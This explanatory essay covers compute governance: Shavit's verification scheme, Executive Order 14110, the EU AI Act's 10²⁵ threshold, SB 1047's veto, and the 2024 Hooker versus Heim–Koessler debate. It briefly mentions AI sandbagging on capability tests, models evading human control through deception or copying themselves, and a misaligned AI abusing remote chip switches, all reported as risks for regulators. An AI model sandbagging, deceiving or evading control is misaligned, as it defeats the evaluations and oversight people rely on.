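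Such checks would affect very few people. Sastry and colleagues say that enough cloud capacity for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at least $100 million. That figure is cautious, because their assumptions of 30% utilisation and $5.60 per chip-hour imply a cost of about $520 million.

The role of cloud providers is a weaker point in the case. Heim observed that most leading AI companies either are cloud providers or partner with one, so under a licensing system that relied on providers, a company would often have to police itself or its business partner. Sastry and colleagues recognize this conflict of interest and want regulators to make the decisions and providers only to carry them out.

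### Shavit's scheme for verifying training runs

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a chinchilla?* (2023) addressed the harder case of parties that do not trust one another and have no common authority above them. Two states might agree not to train models above a certain size, for example, and each would want proof that the other was complying. Shavit's answer, as Heim and as Sastry and colleagues describe it, has three main parts: the parties track who owns advanced chips, the chips keep secure logs of their work, and the owner uses these logs to show inspectors how it used its computing capacity.

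The third part relies on proof of learning, a technique that lets a developer demonstrate that it trained a particular model using a particular amount of compute. For example, inspectors might know that a cluster could have trained either one model above the agreed limit or ten below it. If the owner presents proofs for the ten and these account for the cluster's whole capacity, it could not also have trained the larger one.

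Real clusters also process users' requests and run other programs, such as climate simulations. The owner would then have to prove that the rest of the capacity did not go into training, and Heim said in June 2023 that how to do this was an open research question. He also wanted on-site inspections because he assumed somebody would eventually break any protection built into a chip.

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in 2023 that AI would be much harder to control by treaty than nuclear weapons, because inspectors can count warheads but AI is digital. Shavit's scheme addresses part of this objection, because chips are also physical and countable, although they have many uses and a warhead has only one.

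### How much support the approach had

Compute governance had influential supporters by the middle of 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told American legislators that they might require licences for models above a compute or capability threshold. Heim said that interest began with the chip controls and spread as heads of AI companies started to describe compute as a promising way to monitor and enforce rules. By March 2024 both the United States and the European Union had adopted training compute thresholds, and Heim and colleagues described compute governance as already under way.

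This is evidence that the idea appealed to some powerful people, but only weak evidence that specialists agreed with it. Even the February 2024 paper states that its authors do not necessarily agree with every claim in it, and they disagree about which mechanisms they would want. Support for using compute as a source of information was probably much broader than support for a compute reserve or a shared veto over training runs.

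Heim also reported resistance. Some people feared that governments would interfere with their own computers, and circulated pictures of flags with a GPU and the words "come and take it". Wiblin mentioned the worry that large AI companies would use regulation to shut out small ones. Heim thought it "quite a stretch" to expect everyone to accept a licence for training, because most people would rather forbid the release of a dangerous model than its creation. Such a licence makes sense only to someone who thinks that a model can be dangerous even if it is never released, for example because someone might steal it.

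### Heim's reservations and the forecasts of June 2023

Advocates stated most of the weaknesses of their approach themselves. Heim told Wiblin several times that compute was a "blunt tool". Taking chips away prevents good uses as well as bad ones, and the same kinds of chip have many uses unrelated to AI. He also said that compute is "not self-sufficient; you always need to add it to other stuff." He said that people had once spoken of compute governance as a solution to the whole problem of governing AI, and that he had changed his mind about this over time.

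His other reservation was that the approach would fail if compute stopped being scarce. If someone invented an algorithm so efficient that anyone could train GPT-4 on a smartphone, governments would have nothing left to control. Wiblin asked him when, without such a breakthrough, an individual could train a model like GPT-4 for about $100,000.

Heim estimated in the interview that the cost of training GPT-4 would take seven to eight years to fall from around $100 million to $100,000, which is about ten halvings. He assumed that better algorithms halved the compute needed every year and that the price of compute halved every two years. Together these give one and a half halvings a year, so ten would take a little under seven years. If the price of compute instead halves every two and a half years, a rate he had used earlier in the interview, the answer is just over seven.

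He added that it would probably take longer. His figure for algorithmic progress came from image recognition and might not apply to language models. New ideas might become harder to find, and the leading companies had stopped publishing theirs. Chip memory was also growing more slowly than chip speed, so a small cluster might be fast enough to train a large model but unable to hold it. However, he suspected that the $100 million covered the whole development of GPT-4, and that the final training run had cost perhaps less than half of that. Starting from $50 million would shorten his estimate by about eight months.

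Wiblin was more pessimistic than his guest. The statements in the interview and in its written introduction differ enough that they need to be kept apart:

| Source, June 2023 | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| Heim | On current trends, training a model like GPT-4 costs $100,000 in seven to eight years, though probably later | 2030–2031 or later |
| Wiblin | An individual can do this within 15 years, and maybe within 10 | 2033–2038 |
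| Wiblin | People can train "really dangerous" models on home computers in something like 10 years | About 2033 |
| Wiblin | Governments can deny people access to compute-intensive training for five or 10 years | 2028–2033 |
| Introduction by Wiblin and Harris | A home computer can train what once needed an AI supercomputer in a decade or two | 2033–2043 |

The phrase "compute governance era" appears in the programme's title and introduction, and the introduction's estimate of the era's length is "a decade or two". Heim gave no firm length. He said that training compute had grown faster than the trends working against governance, which "buys us a couple of more years", and then mentioned 10, 20 and 30 too vaguely to test.

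None of the dates in the table falls before 2028. Heim's forecast is the easiest to check because he gave a price, a model and his assumptions, but anyone checking it must decide what counts as a model like GPT-4. Heim noted that developers could already train a cheap model on the outputs of a stronger one and get surprisingly close to it, and that nobody had a good way to measure whether the copy was as capable in all areas. The assumption about algorithms is easier to test, since researchers can measure each year how much compute a given result requires.

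Heim and Wiblin agreed that governments would eventually need something besides control of compute. Heim hoped that the companies and states with the most compute would always have better models than criminals, and could use them for defence. Wiblin thought this might mean letting AI systems fight one another at speeds no human could follow, and found the prospect frightening.

### Privacy and the concentration of power

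Sastry and colleagues devote a chapter to the ways compute governance could do harm. Nearly everything people do now involves computers, so monitoring computation can reveal private matters. Cloud providers' reports on their customers could expose personal information and trade secrets. A regulator that collected reports from every leading developer would have an unusually complete picture of the state of AI, which foreign spies and competitors would try to steal. Officials who left for industry jobs could also take valuable knowledge with them. A leak might spread the techniques that the rules were meant to contain.

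They are just as worried about the concentration and misuse of power. The reserve described above would let a few officials set the pace of an entire technology, a power societies rarely give anyone. Requiring several parties to approve each large training run would stop one company from making a reckless decision alone, but it would also give every party a veto over technical progress. Remote switches in chips could let a hostile hacker or a misaligned AI system shut down computers people depend on. Companies might persuade regulators to use these powers against their rivals, and an oppressive government could use them against its citizens. The paper cites Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard, critics of AI regulation who had raised similar objections in 2023.

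The authors' main safeguard is to keep the rules narrow, leaving consumer devices and small-scale computing alone and regulating only chips made for AI data centres. They estimate that these chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. They would reserve advance controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate, such as a catastrophe or a threat to national security. They also ask for judicial review, protection for whistleblowers, and a review at least once a year of every threshold and list of controlled chips, because these go out of date quickly.

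Two of the paper's warnings conflict. Narrow rules protect privacy only because dangerous training currently needs many specialised chips. As that requirement falls, governments must either extend the rules to ever smaller computers or accept that some dangerous models will fall outside them. Wiblin expected pressure to extend the rules. Sastry and colleagues would instead accept the gap, use other kinds of regulation for compute that governments cannot reasonably control, and direct some of the most powerful compute towards defences against cyberattacks and biological threats.

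## The first compute thresholds in law, 2023–2024

President Biden signed the executive order that set the first legal compute threshold on 30 October 2023, about three and a half months before Sastry and colleagues published their case for governing AI through compute. The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, also set one. That August, California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later.

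### Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of Biden's order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". To meet the definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be usable in many contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. Examples of such tasks in the order were helping non-experts to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Models that met the definition were covered even if they had built-in safeguards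 against misuse.

A company cannot reliably tell before training whether a model will have such abilities. Until the Secretary set other technical conditions, the order instead required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of a virus, the threshold was 10²³.

A biological model could cross the order's compute threshold with too few parameters to count as a dual-use foundation model. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 5 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²³ operations, which is enough to cross it. The order also did not specify what share of the training data had to be biological. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that outsiders would struggle to check this share, and that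 models trained on mixed data are hard to classify.

A company above the threshold had to report its current and planned training, its security measures, the results of its red-teaming, and who held the model's parameters. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was to write guidance for the red-teaming tests. Until it did so, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on using software to influence real or virtual events, and on a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 neither required companies to run such tests nor allowed officials to stop a training run. Heim and Koessler still expected the order to push companies towards testing and better security, because companies would not want to look irresponsible to the regulator.

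The order also set a threshold for hardware. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a cluster with a maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its existence, location and capacity if its machines were in one data centre and connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. About 100,000 H100 chips would reach that speed with 16-bit numbers, and about half as many with 8-bit numbers. The order did not specify which precision to use. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, a cluster at the threshold could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

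A smaller cluster, such as the 20,000 H100s that Amazon had announced, would need nearly five months to do the same work. An American developer who used it would still have to report the model, but the rules for foreigners were different. The order directed the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The interim test for these models required both more than 10²⁶ operations and a cluster with a top speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. A foreign company that rented 20,000 H100s for five months would have fallen below the speed threshold, so its provider would not have had to report it.

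The Commerce Department proposed the cloud rules in January 2024 without setting a compute threshold. That September, it proposed a lasting reporting rule for developers. The future of both proposals became uncertain when President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025.

### Article 51 of the AI Act

The European threshold determines which duties a developer has, and these go well beyond reporting. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives two ways for a general-purpose model to count as posing systemic risk. Either the model has "high-impact capabilities", or the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training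 took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

Developers can rebut the presumption. As Heim and Koessler read the Act, a developer who shows that a model above the line does not pose systemic risk may stop the extra evaluations and drop any precautionary security measures. A model below the line can still count as posing systemic risk if tests show that it is among the most capable.

For its own decisions, the Commission must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII of the final text, which the Council of the EU (2024) published:

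- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a substitute such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

Only the criterion on reach includes a number. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. This criterion reflects a different idea of risk, since a widely used model can do large-scale damage by failing even if it is not unusually capable. The criteria also mention biological sequences, but unlike the American rules, the Act sets no separate compute threshold for biological models.

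The lawmakers explained their use of compute in a recital, a passage that gives the reasons for a law without creating duties. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" at the time the Act took effect. The EU's rule that fine-tuning and synthetic data count towards the total also comes from this recital, whereas the American order did not specify which stages counted. The EU counts only floating-point operations, so training with integers could in principle fall outside the presumption. Heim and Koessler recommend counting operations of any type.

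The same recital calls the threshold "initial" and says that it should change with technology. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the number or add benchmarks through delegated acts, which are binding measures that don't require a new law. It may do so when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient, so that the thresholds "reflect the state of the art". Heim and Koessler infer that the number should track the most advanced models, since the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with them. They suspect that the mention of hardware may reflect a misunderstanding. Better chips make 10²⁵ operations cheaper, so more companies can afford them, but they don't make a model trained with that many operations more capable. The number was still 10²⁵ in July 2026.

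All developers of general-purpose models have duties on documentation, transparency and copyright. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and the hardware they run on, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The risks they must assess include those that arise during development. Article 55 requires standardised, up-to-date evaluation methods, including documented attempts to make the model misbehave. The developers' technical documentation must include the evaluation results and criteria. Heim and Koessler found these duties vague and expected codes of practice to settle which safeguards a particular model needs.

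### California's Senate Bill 1047

Other legislators took up the idea in 2024. In the US Senate, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework in which a compute threshold would trigger notification, testing and a licence before release. The proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act had several tiers and would have required developers in the higher ones to get a permit before training. An early draft of a Chinese AI law included training compute among the criteria for "critical AI".

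The California bill got furthest. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and it passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). After amendment, it covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the compute cost more than $100 million at prices from the start of training.

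The cost test would have made little difference at first, because 10²⁶ operations cost about $520 million at the prices Sastry and colleagues assumed. If the price of compute halves every two to two and a half years, that falls to $100 million in five or six years. After that, a developer would need more than 10²⁶ operations to come under the law, and that number would keep rising as chips became cheaper. The bill would thus have spared smaller companies without an amendment. It made no such allowance for better algorithms, which let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations and less money.

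If a company had fine-tuned someone else's covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the bill would also have treated the result as a new covered model, for which that company would presumably have been responsible. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* also mentions a $10 million spending threshold for such projects. Ordinary fine-tuning would have stayed well below the compute threshold. Even at 14% of pre-training compute, the largest share Heim and Koessler had found in a language model, fine-tuning a model at the 10²⁶ threshold takes 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

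The California bill would have required developers of covered models, and the companies that supplied their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down any model they controlled directly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). According to Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, the bill aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction, and would have imposed a form of liability on developers. Elon Musk supported the bill. OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed it, and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi criticised it as a potential threat to innovation.

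### Where the numbers came from

Section 4.2 of Biden's order gives no reason for any of its numbers. Recital 111 of the AI Act explains why the EU counts compute, but not why the presumption begins at 10²⁵ instead of, say, 3 × 10²⁵. Neither text names the person or body that proposed the figures. The nearest thing to an official explanation is the European Commission's 2024 Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. It states that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing, but it gives no calculation to support the figure.

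The origin of the American figure is a little easier to trace. Some people had proposed a threshold at "more training compute than already-deployed systems", with 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP as examples. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes both the order and the California bill as in line with these proposals, though this does not prove that the White House took its number from them. In practice, neither American threshold covered existing models.

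| Legal line | Models above it in mid-2024 |
|---|---|
| US order, 10²⁶ | None known |
| US order, 10²³ for biological models | One, by estimate |
| AI Act, 10²⁵ | Inflection-2 and Llama 3.1 405B, by their developers' accounts; GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5, by estimate |
| SB 1047, 10²⁶ and $100 million | None known |

Most of these classifications depend on outsiders' estimates. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the American threshold and twice the European one, but Epoch AI's margin of error for that model is wide enough that the true figure could be above or below either threshold. Legally, only the developer had to know the figure, and OpenAI did, but the public could be much less sure whom the thresholds affected.

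Heim and Koessler argue that a government able to examine only a few models should start with those larger than any before them, because these may have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted. A government that also covers the current frontier can check companies' claims that their existing models are safe, but it will burden the developers of some models that turn out to be harmless. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, so the tenfold gap between the two thresholds amounted to about 20 months of growth. Both arguments set the threshold relative to the largest existing models, and neither depends on evidence that models become dangerous at a particular number of operations.

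The biological threshold of 10²³ operations is harder to explain in this way. More than 200 models of all kinds had passed it by the time of the law journal article, compared with two in 2017, so it was far below the frontier for general models. Yet the protein model AlphaFold 2 was below it. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold suited biology at all, because researchers had done little work on scaling laws in biology and specialised biological tools typically need about a hundredth of the compute of general models.

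### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) described the dispute as a choice between regulating systems by the cost and number of computations and regulating them by their actual risks. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when it performed basic functions, without considering whether it operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

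He had some evidence for the point about small models. Researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for new drugs, so that it sought toxic molecules. In less than six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents and new compounds that the researchers predicted to be at least as deadly. Turning a list of molecules into a weapon would still take much more work, but no threshold near 10²⁶ operations would bring such a program to a regulator's attention.

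This is a stronger reason to add a rule for specialised models, as Biden's order had done for biology, than to leave the largest models without one. Newsom's complaint about basic functions is a reason not to cover smaller models on the same terms, since that would have imposed strict standards on many more harmless uses. Both complaints favour regulating by use. Heim and Koessler agree that most AI rules should not depend on compute, and that discrimination in hiring, for example, calls for rules on the application. They see no conflict between such rules and a compute threshold for the few models that might cause large-scale harm, and the AI Act has both.

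Newsom accepted much of the case for acting, writing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, that safety protocols were necessary, and that the state might have to act without Congress. On the day of the veto, he announced that leading experts would help the state with its approach to AI. He also said that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. The bill would have partly addressed this by letting a state agency update the compute thresholds.

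His demand for evidence was harder to meet. He would not accept a law without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. No known model had yet been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so nobody could test the models the bill was written to cover. Its supporters could only extrapolate from smaller models, and there was already disagreement about how far compute allowed them to do that.

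## Does training compute measure risk? The dispute of 2024

Researchers had been arguing about Newsom's objection for months before he made it. Heim and Koessler published the main defence of thresholds in May. Two months before the veto, Hooker (2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Heim and Koessler revised their paper in August to answer her.

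Sara Hooker led Cohere For AI, the research arm of the language model developer Cohere. She knew the other side well, having co-signed the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues and the 2023 paper in which Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued for regulating frontier models. She also thanked Heim and Anderljung for comments on her essay.

### The case for compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler connect training compute to risk only indirectly, through loss and capabilities, and they describe exceptions at each step. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, although on some of these tasks, even larger models did better again. A more capable model also reaches more people, so more people are harmed if it fails, but it may fail less often. They say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

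In their view, compute's advantage is that regulators can use it in practice. A developer can easily calculate the figure before training, so a rule can apply from the start, for instance by requiring protection against theft of the model during training. Cloud providers can check the figure without seeing the model or its data.

Compute thresholds are also hard to evade. With a given design and training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, whereas one who deliberately does badly on a benchmark keeps the ability that the benchmark was supposed to detect. But as methods improve, developers can train equally capable models with less compute than the threshold. Heim and Koessler describe this as natural progress, not circumvention. The distinction matters for judging a company's honesty, but the regulator misses the model in both cases.

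Finally, training cost rises with compute, so a threshold can spare startups and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $70 million and one of 10²⁵ costs $7 million. They assume that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call "rather optimistic", and their total implies that the chips run at about 70% of peak speed. At 40%, the larger run would cost about $125 million, and under the assumptions of Sastry and colleagues it would cost about $520 million. A small laboratory could not afford the larger run at any of these estimates, but a well-funded startup could afford the smaller one at a tenth of the cost. The argument therefore supports the American threshold of 10²⁶ better than the European one of 10²⁵.

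They conclude that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more reversible the duties that depend on it should be, so they want a threshold to serve only as a first filter. Other regulators use thresholds in a similar way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological assessment by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and investigates further only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks. The Digital Services Act is the closer comparison, because a large audience, like a large training run, only makes harm more likely or more serious, whereas a contaminant does harm itself.

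### Capability tests, users and money

The obvious alternative is to test what a model can do. Heim and Koessler agree that capabilities are closer to risk than compute is, but think tests would make a poor first filter. Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter the results. Testers can show that a model has an ability, but can hardly prove that it lacks one. Researchers use several competing benchmarks for the same skill, so a developer can choose the most favourable. A model could also underperform on purpose, either because its developer trained it to or because the model itself is deceptive, which researchers call sandbagging. Above all, testing requires a model, so the results cannot determine what a developer must do before training begins.

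*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo and colleagues, adds practical difficulties with testing models directly. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires rare expertise and sensitive information. Outsiders need far more access to a model to check a developer's test results than to check how much compute was used, and developers have been reluctant to give it. Heim and Koessler cited this article before it was published, so it is not an independent check on their reasoning.

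Some researchers would keep compute as the measure but adjust it for better algorithms. "Effective compute" is the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. If a new method halves the compute needed, a run of 10²⁵ operations using that method counts as 2 × 10²⁵. The result depends on how performance is measured, and calculating it may expose a company's trade secrets. Heim and Koessler consider the idea highly promising but advise regulators not to use it yet.

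The number of users is easier to measure. It tracks the risk of accidents well and the risk of misuse to some extent. But nobody knows the number until release, and it doesn't track dangers that arise before then, such as theft.

| Possible trigger | Link to risk | Easy to measure | Hard to evade | Known before training | Outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
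| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

These ratings are a selection from what Heim and Koessler call a "first-pass ranking", and they reflect the judgement of two supporters of thresholds. Compute gets the top rating in every column except the link to risk. Anyone who cares mainly about the link to risk will reach a different verdict.

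Defenders of compute thresholds do not favor money spent as a separate trigger. Transformer, an AI policy publication, ran *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* the month after Newsom's veto. The article dismisses spending, number of users and a model's "demonstrated impact" as less closely related to performance than compute. Its claim about spending is hard to reconcile with its argument that thresholds spare startups because compute and cost are closely correlated. Better objections to a spending trigger are that a fixed sum buys more compute each year and that prices depend on discounts outsiders may not know about.

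### Small models that beat large ones

Much of Hooker's evidence against the link between compute and capability comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models by test scores. Among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, the average of the best daily scores rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. A growing number of larger models scored below the best small one. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, scored below Meta's Llama 3 8B, and Aya 23 8B outscored BLOOM 176B despite having less than a twentieth of its parameters.

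She gives several reasons. Developers had learned to remove duplicates and poor material from their data, so models learned more from fewer operations. They also improved models after pre-training by teaching them to follow instructions, training them on the outputs of stronger models, or giving them search tools and longer documents to work from. She adds that extra scale is inefficient because much of it goes into learning rare patterns in the data. A new design could also change the relationship between compute and performance altogether, as earlier ones had. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to teach a network to recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same with two ordinary processor cores and four GPUs.

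The leaderboard comparisons are weaker evidence against thresholds than they look, because they count parameters, while the thresholds count operations. A small model that beats a large one may have used more training compute, as Qwen3-8B did compared with GPT-3. Hooker also compares the best small model with every large one, including old and badly trained ones. Transformer replies that although small models sometimes win, the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Both can be true, but Transformer's point matters more for a rule meant to identify the leading models.

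Hooker's evidence is stronger against a threshold that stays fixed for years. If a small model in 2024 can do what only a large one could do in 2022, a fixed threshold no longer covers capabilities it once covered. Researchers' estimates of how fast this happens differ.

The two sides also interpret the same estimate differently. Both cite a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues, which found that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Hooker concludes that counting training operations misses much of what makes a model powerful. Heim and Koessler answer that regulators can allow for these improvements by setting the threshold about ten times lower. They also expect that the improvements will not let a model "leapfrog" several generations of larger ones, partly because some of the techniques work better on large models. If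 training compute grows fourfold a year, a gain of 5 to 20 times equals about one to two years of scaling. That is a large margin for a legal threshold, but it does not change how models rank if everyone can use the same techniques.

Hooker overstates her case when she says thresholds completely ignore these gains. The EU counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, though she is right that it leaves out inference.

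### Predicting what a model will be able to do

Hooker's second objection is about forecasting. She thinks nobody can say what becomes dangerous at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, as a government that sets a threshold there should be able to do. The link between loss and particular abilities is irregular, and researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models because each data point requires an expensive training run. Small errors then grow as the projection gets longer, which is a bigger problem for legislators than for a developer planning its next model. Some abilities are more predictable, such as writing code, where performance has followed a fairly regular curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Hooker therefore recommends that policymakers name the risks and the period they care about, so that forecasters can concentrate on them.

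Heim and Koessler accept most of this but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that the threshold marks the size beyond which no one has experience with models, and that regulators should raise it as they learn that models of a given size are safe. This is a good defence of a threshold just above the largest tested model, where Biden's order put it, but a weaker defence of one that stays fixed while developers pass it and learn what such models can do.

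Hooker also objects that the governments never justified their choice of numbers, and the legal texts indeed contain no justification. She thinks the figures in Biden's order probably influenced the European discussion, and cites the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who said they had huge "signaling power".

### What counts as one model

Hooker concedes that a count of operations does not depend on the type of chip and that cloud providers might be able to infer it. But she objects that the laws did not say how to count. She asks whether a mixture-of-experts model should count all its experts or only those active for a given request. An ensemble combines several separately trained models when answering, and a cascade feeds the output of one model into the next. In both cases, each component could be far below the threshold even though the whole system is powerful. A developer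 can also publish a half-finished model that others continue to train, without anyone adding up the total operations.

Hooker also argues that a single threshold may be unfair to some kinds of model. Multilingual models need more compute for each language they cover, so a threshold could penalise developers for serving more people. Biological models need less compute, and Biden's order set a lower threshold for them, but a developer could avoid it by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Galactica-120B had biological abilities although it was not trained mainly on such data. xTrimoPGLM exceeded the biological threshold sixfold, but Hooker saw no sign that it was more dangerous than its predecessors.

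Lawmakers can settle some of these questions by drafting more carefully. For example, when the parts of a mixture-of-experts model train together, a count of the operations performed already includes every expert. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines did some of this drafting, and the 30% error they allow equals only about two months of growth in training compute at the 2024 rate. Systems made of several models are harder to cover, because a count for one model doesn't measure what the combination can do.

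### Present harms and anticipated ones

Almost every model in use lay below both thresholds, which Hooker saw as a sign of misplaced attention. Even far below either threshold, larger models produce more toxic text and are more likely to reveal private data from their training. Since governments have few technical staff, she wants them to say openly which future dangers justify overlooking the harms of models already in use. Biden's order had at least named some of these dangers.

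In *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer based largely on Hooker's essay, Cohere argues that risk depends on how a model is used. It compares a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by wattage, regardless of whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. Cohere also warns that developers might avoid regulation by holding down their training compute and improving models by other means, and that safety teams might neglect bias and misinformation in favor of "hypothetical and un-evidenced risks". Still, it writes that thresholds are not "entirely without merit".

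Cohere had a commercial interest in the rules, and Hooker's examples of successful small models include two Cohere models, Command R and Aya 23. That is a reason to check her evidence against the public leaderboard scores, but her argument about forecasting does not depend on Cohere's models and should not be dismissed on these grounds.

Transformer replies that thresholds are meant for "anticipated" risks, from abilities that models do not have yet but may soon develop, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. It agrees that thresholds are badly suited to dealing with racial bias or sexual images made of people without their consent. If so, the thresholds are meant to lie above most existing models, as Hooker observes they do. The remaining dispute is about priorities. Better data on scaling would not settle it, because people can agree on what a model may soon do and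 still disagree about how much of a small budget to spend preparing for it.

### Moving thresholds and two-stage tests

Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one that adjusts as the field changes. Each year, regulators would rank models on an index of several measures, possibly including compute, and examine roughly the top 5 to 10%. The index could include tests for the dangers that worry the government most, and regulators could rank general models separately from specialised ones. She compares this to the EU's threshold for being at risk of poverty, 60% of the median income, which adjusts automatically as wages rise. She argues that fixed thresholds work well for stable quantities such as babies' birth weights, but not for compute, which is far from stable.

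A percentile threshold would give regulators a predictable amount of work, which Hooker sees as a way to build their skills. But regulators would examine the top tenth of models even if none were dangerous, and a dangerous model would drop out of that group once enough higher-ranked models appeared. A company could also push its main model out of the top tenth by releasing many weak ones.

Ranking every model also requires results for every model. Transformer's main argument is that if regulators replaced compute thresholds with tests for dangerous abilities, every developer would have to run the tests, which would be a "death knell for many startups". This objection applies less to Hooker's index than to a system based on thorough tests alone, since regulators could rank models by cheap benchmarks first, although these are the easiest to manipulate.

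Like Heim and Koessler, Transformer proposes using a compute threshold to select models and then testing them. If models of the scale then expected for GPT-5 proved harmless, regulators would raise the threshold. The scheme suited a period when leading companies released models of similar ability and compute at about the same time.

By then OpenAI had released o1, a sign that training compute might not remain the main source of capability. Transformer suggests also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or covering any model as capable as those above the threshold. It calls the second option "a bit of a fudge". That option would also require testing smaller models to find out which are equally capable, and the threshold was supposed to limit such testing.

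Abolishing thresholds might not remove compute from the law. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how an American court might consider training compute when deciding whether a developer should have foreseen a harm, or whether it took the precautions its own safety policy promised. For laws that contain a threshold, the article discusses mandatory reviews at set intervals. It cites a survey that found American agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear deadline.

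### Where the disagreement lay

By the end of 2024 the two sides agreed on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Heim and Koessler, like Hooker, held that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, that governments should not rely on it alone, that thresholds must change over time, and that regulators need a standard way to count compute. Heim and Koessler also considered a threshold that would automatically stay a fixed distance below the training compute of the largest model, which is similar to Hooker's moving threshold.

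Heim and Koessler also argue that Hooker misdescribes the regulations. She treats a threshold as a way to sort models by risk, whereas the American order used it mainly to obtain information, and developers can contest the European presumption. Her description fits the EU better than they allow, because developers whose models cross the EU threshold must also reduce risks. Heim and Koessler hope codes of practice will tie that duty to test results.

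The main factual disagreement was about how the connection between training compute and risk would change. Heim and Koessler expected it to weaken gradually, if at all. Hooker thought it was already changing fast and that new designs would disrupt it further. The question could be settled by tracking how often and how soon models well below a threshold matched the best models above it.

A year later, in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) still found "a clear lack of consensus" on compute thresholds. He describes one camp that supports them if governments design them well, another that rejects them as poor proxies for risk, and a third that would combine compute with measures more closely tied to risk. The camps overlap, since Heim and Koessler, whom he puts in the first, also want capability tests, and Hooker, his example of the second, would accept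 compute as one part of an index.

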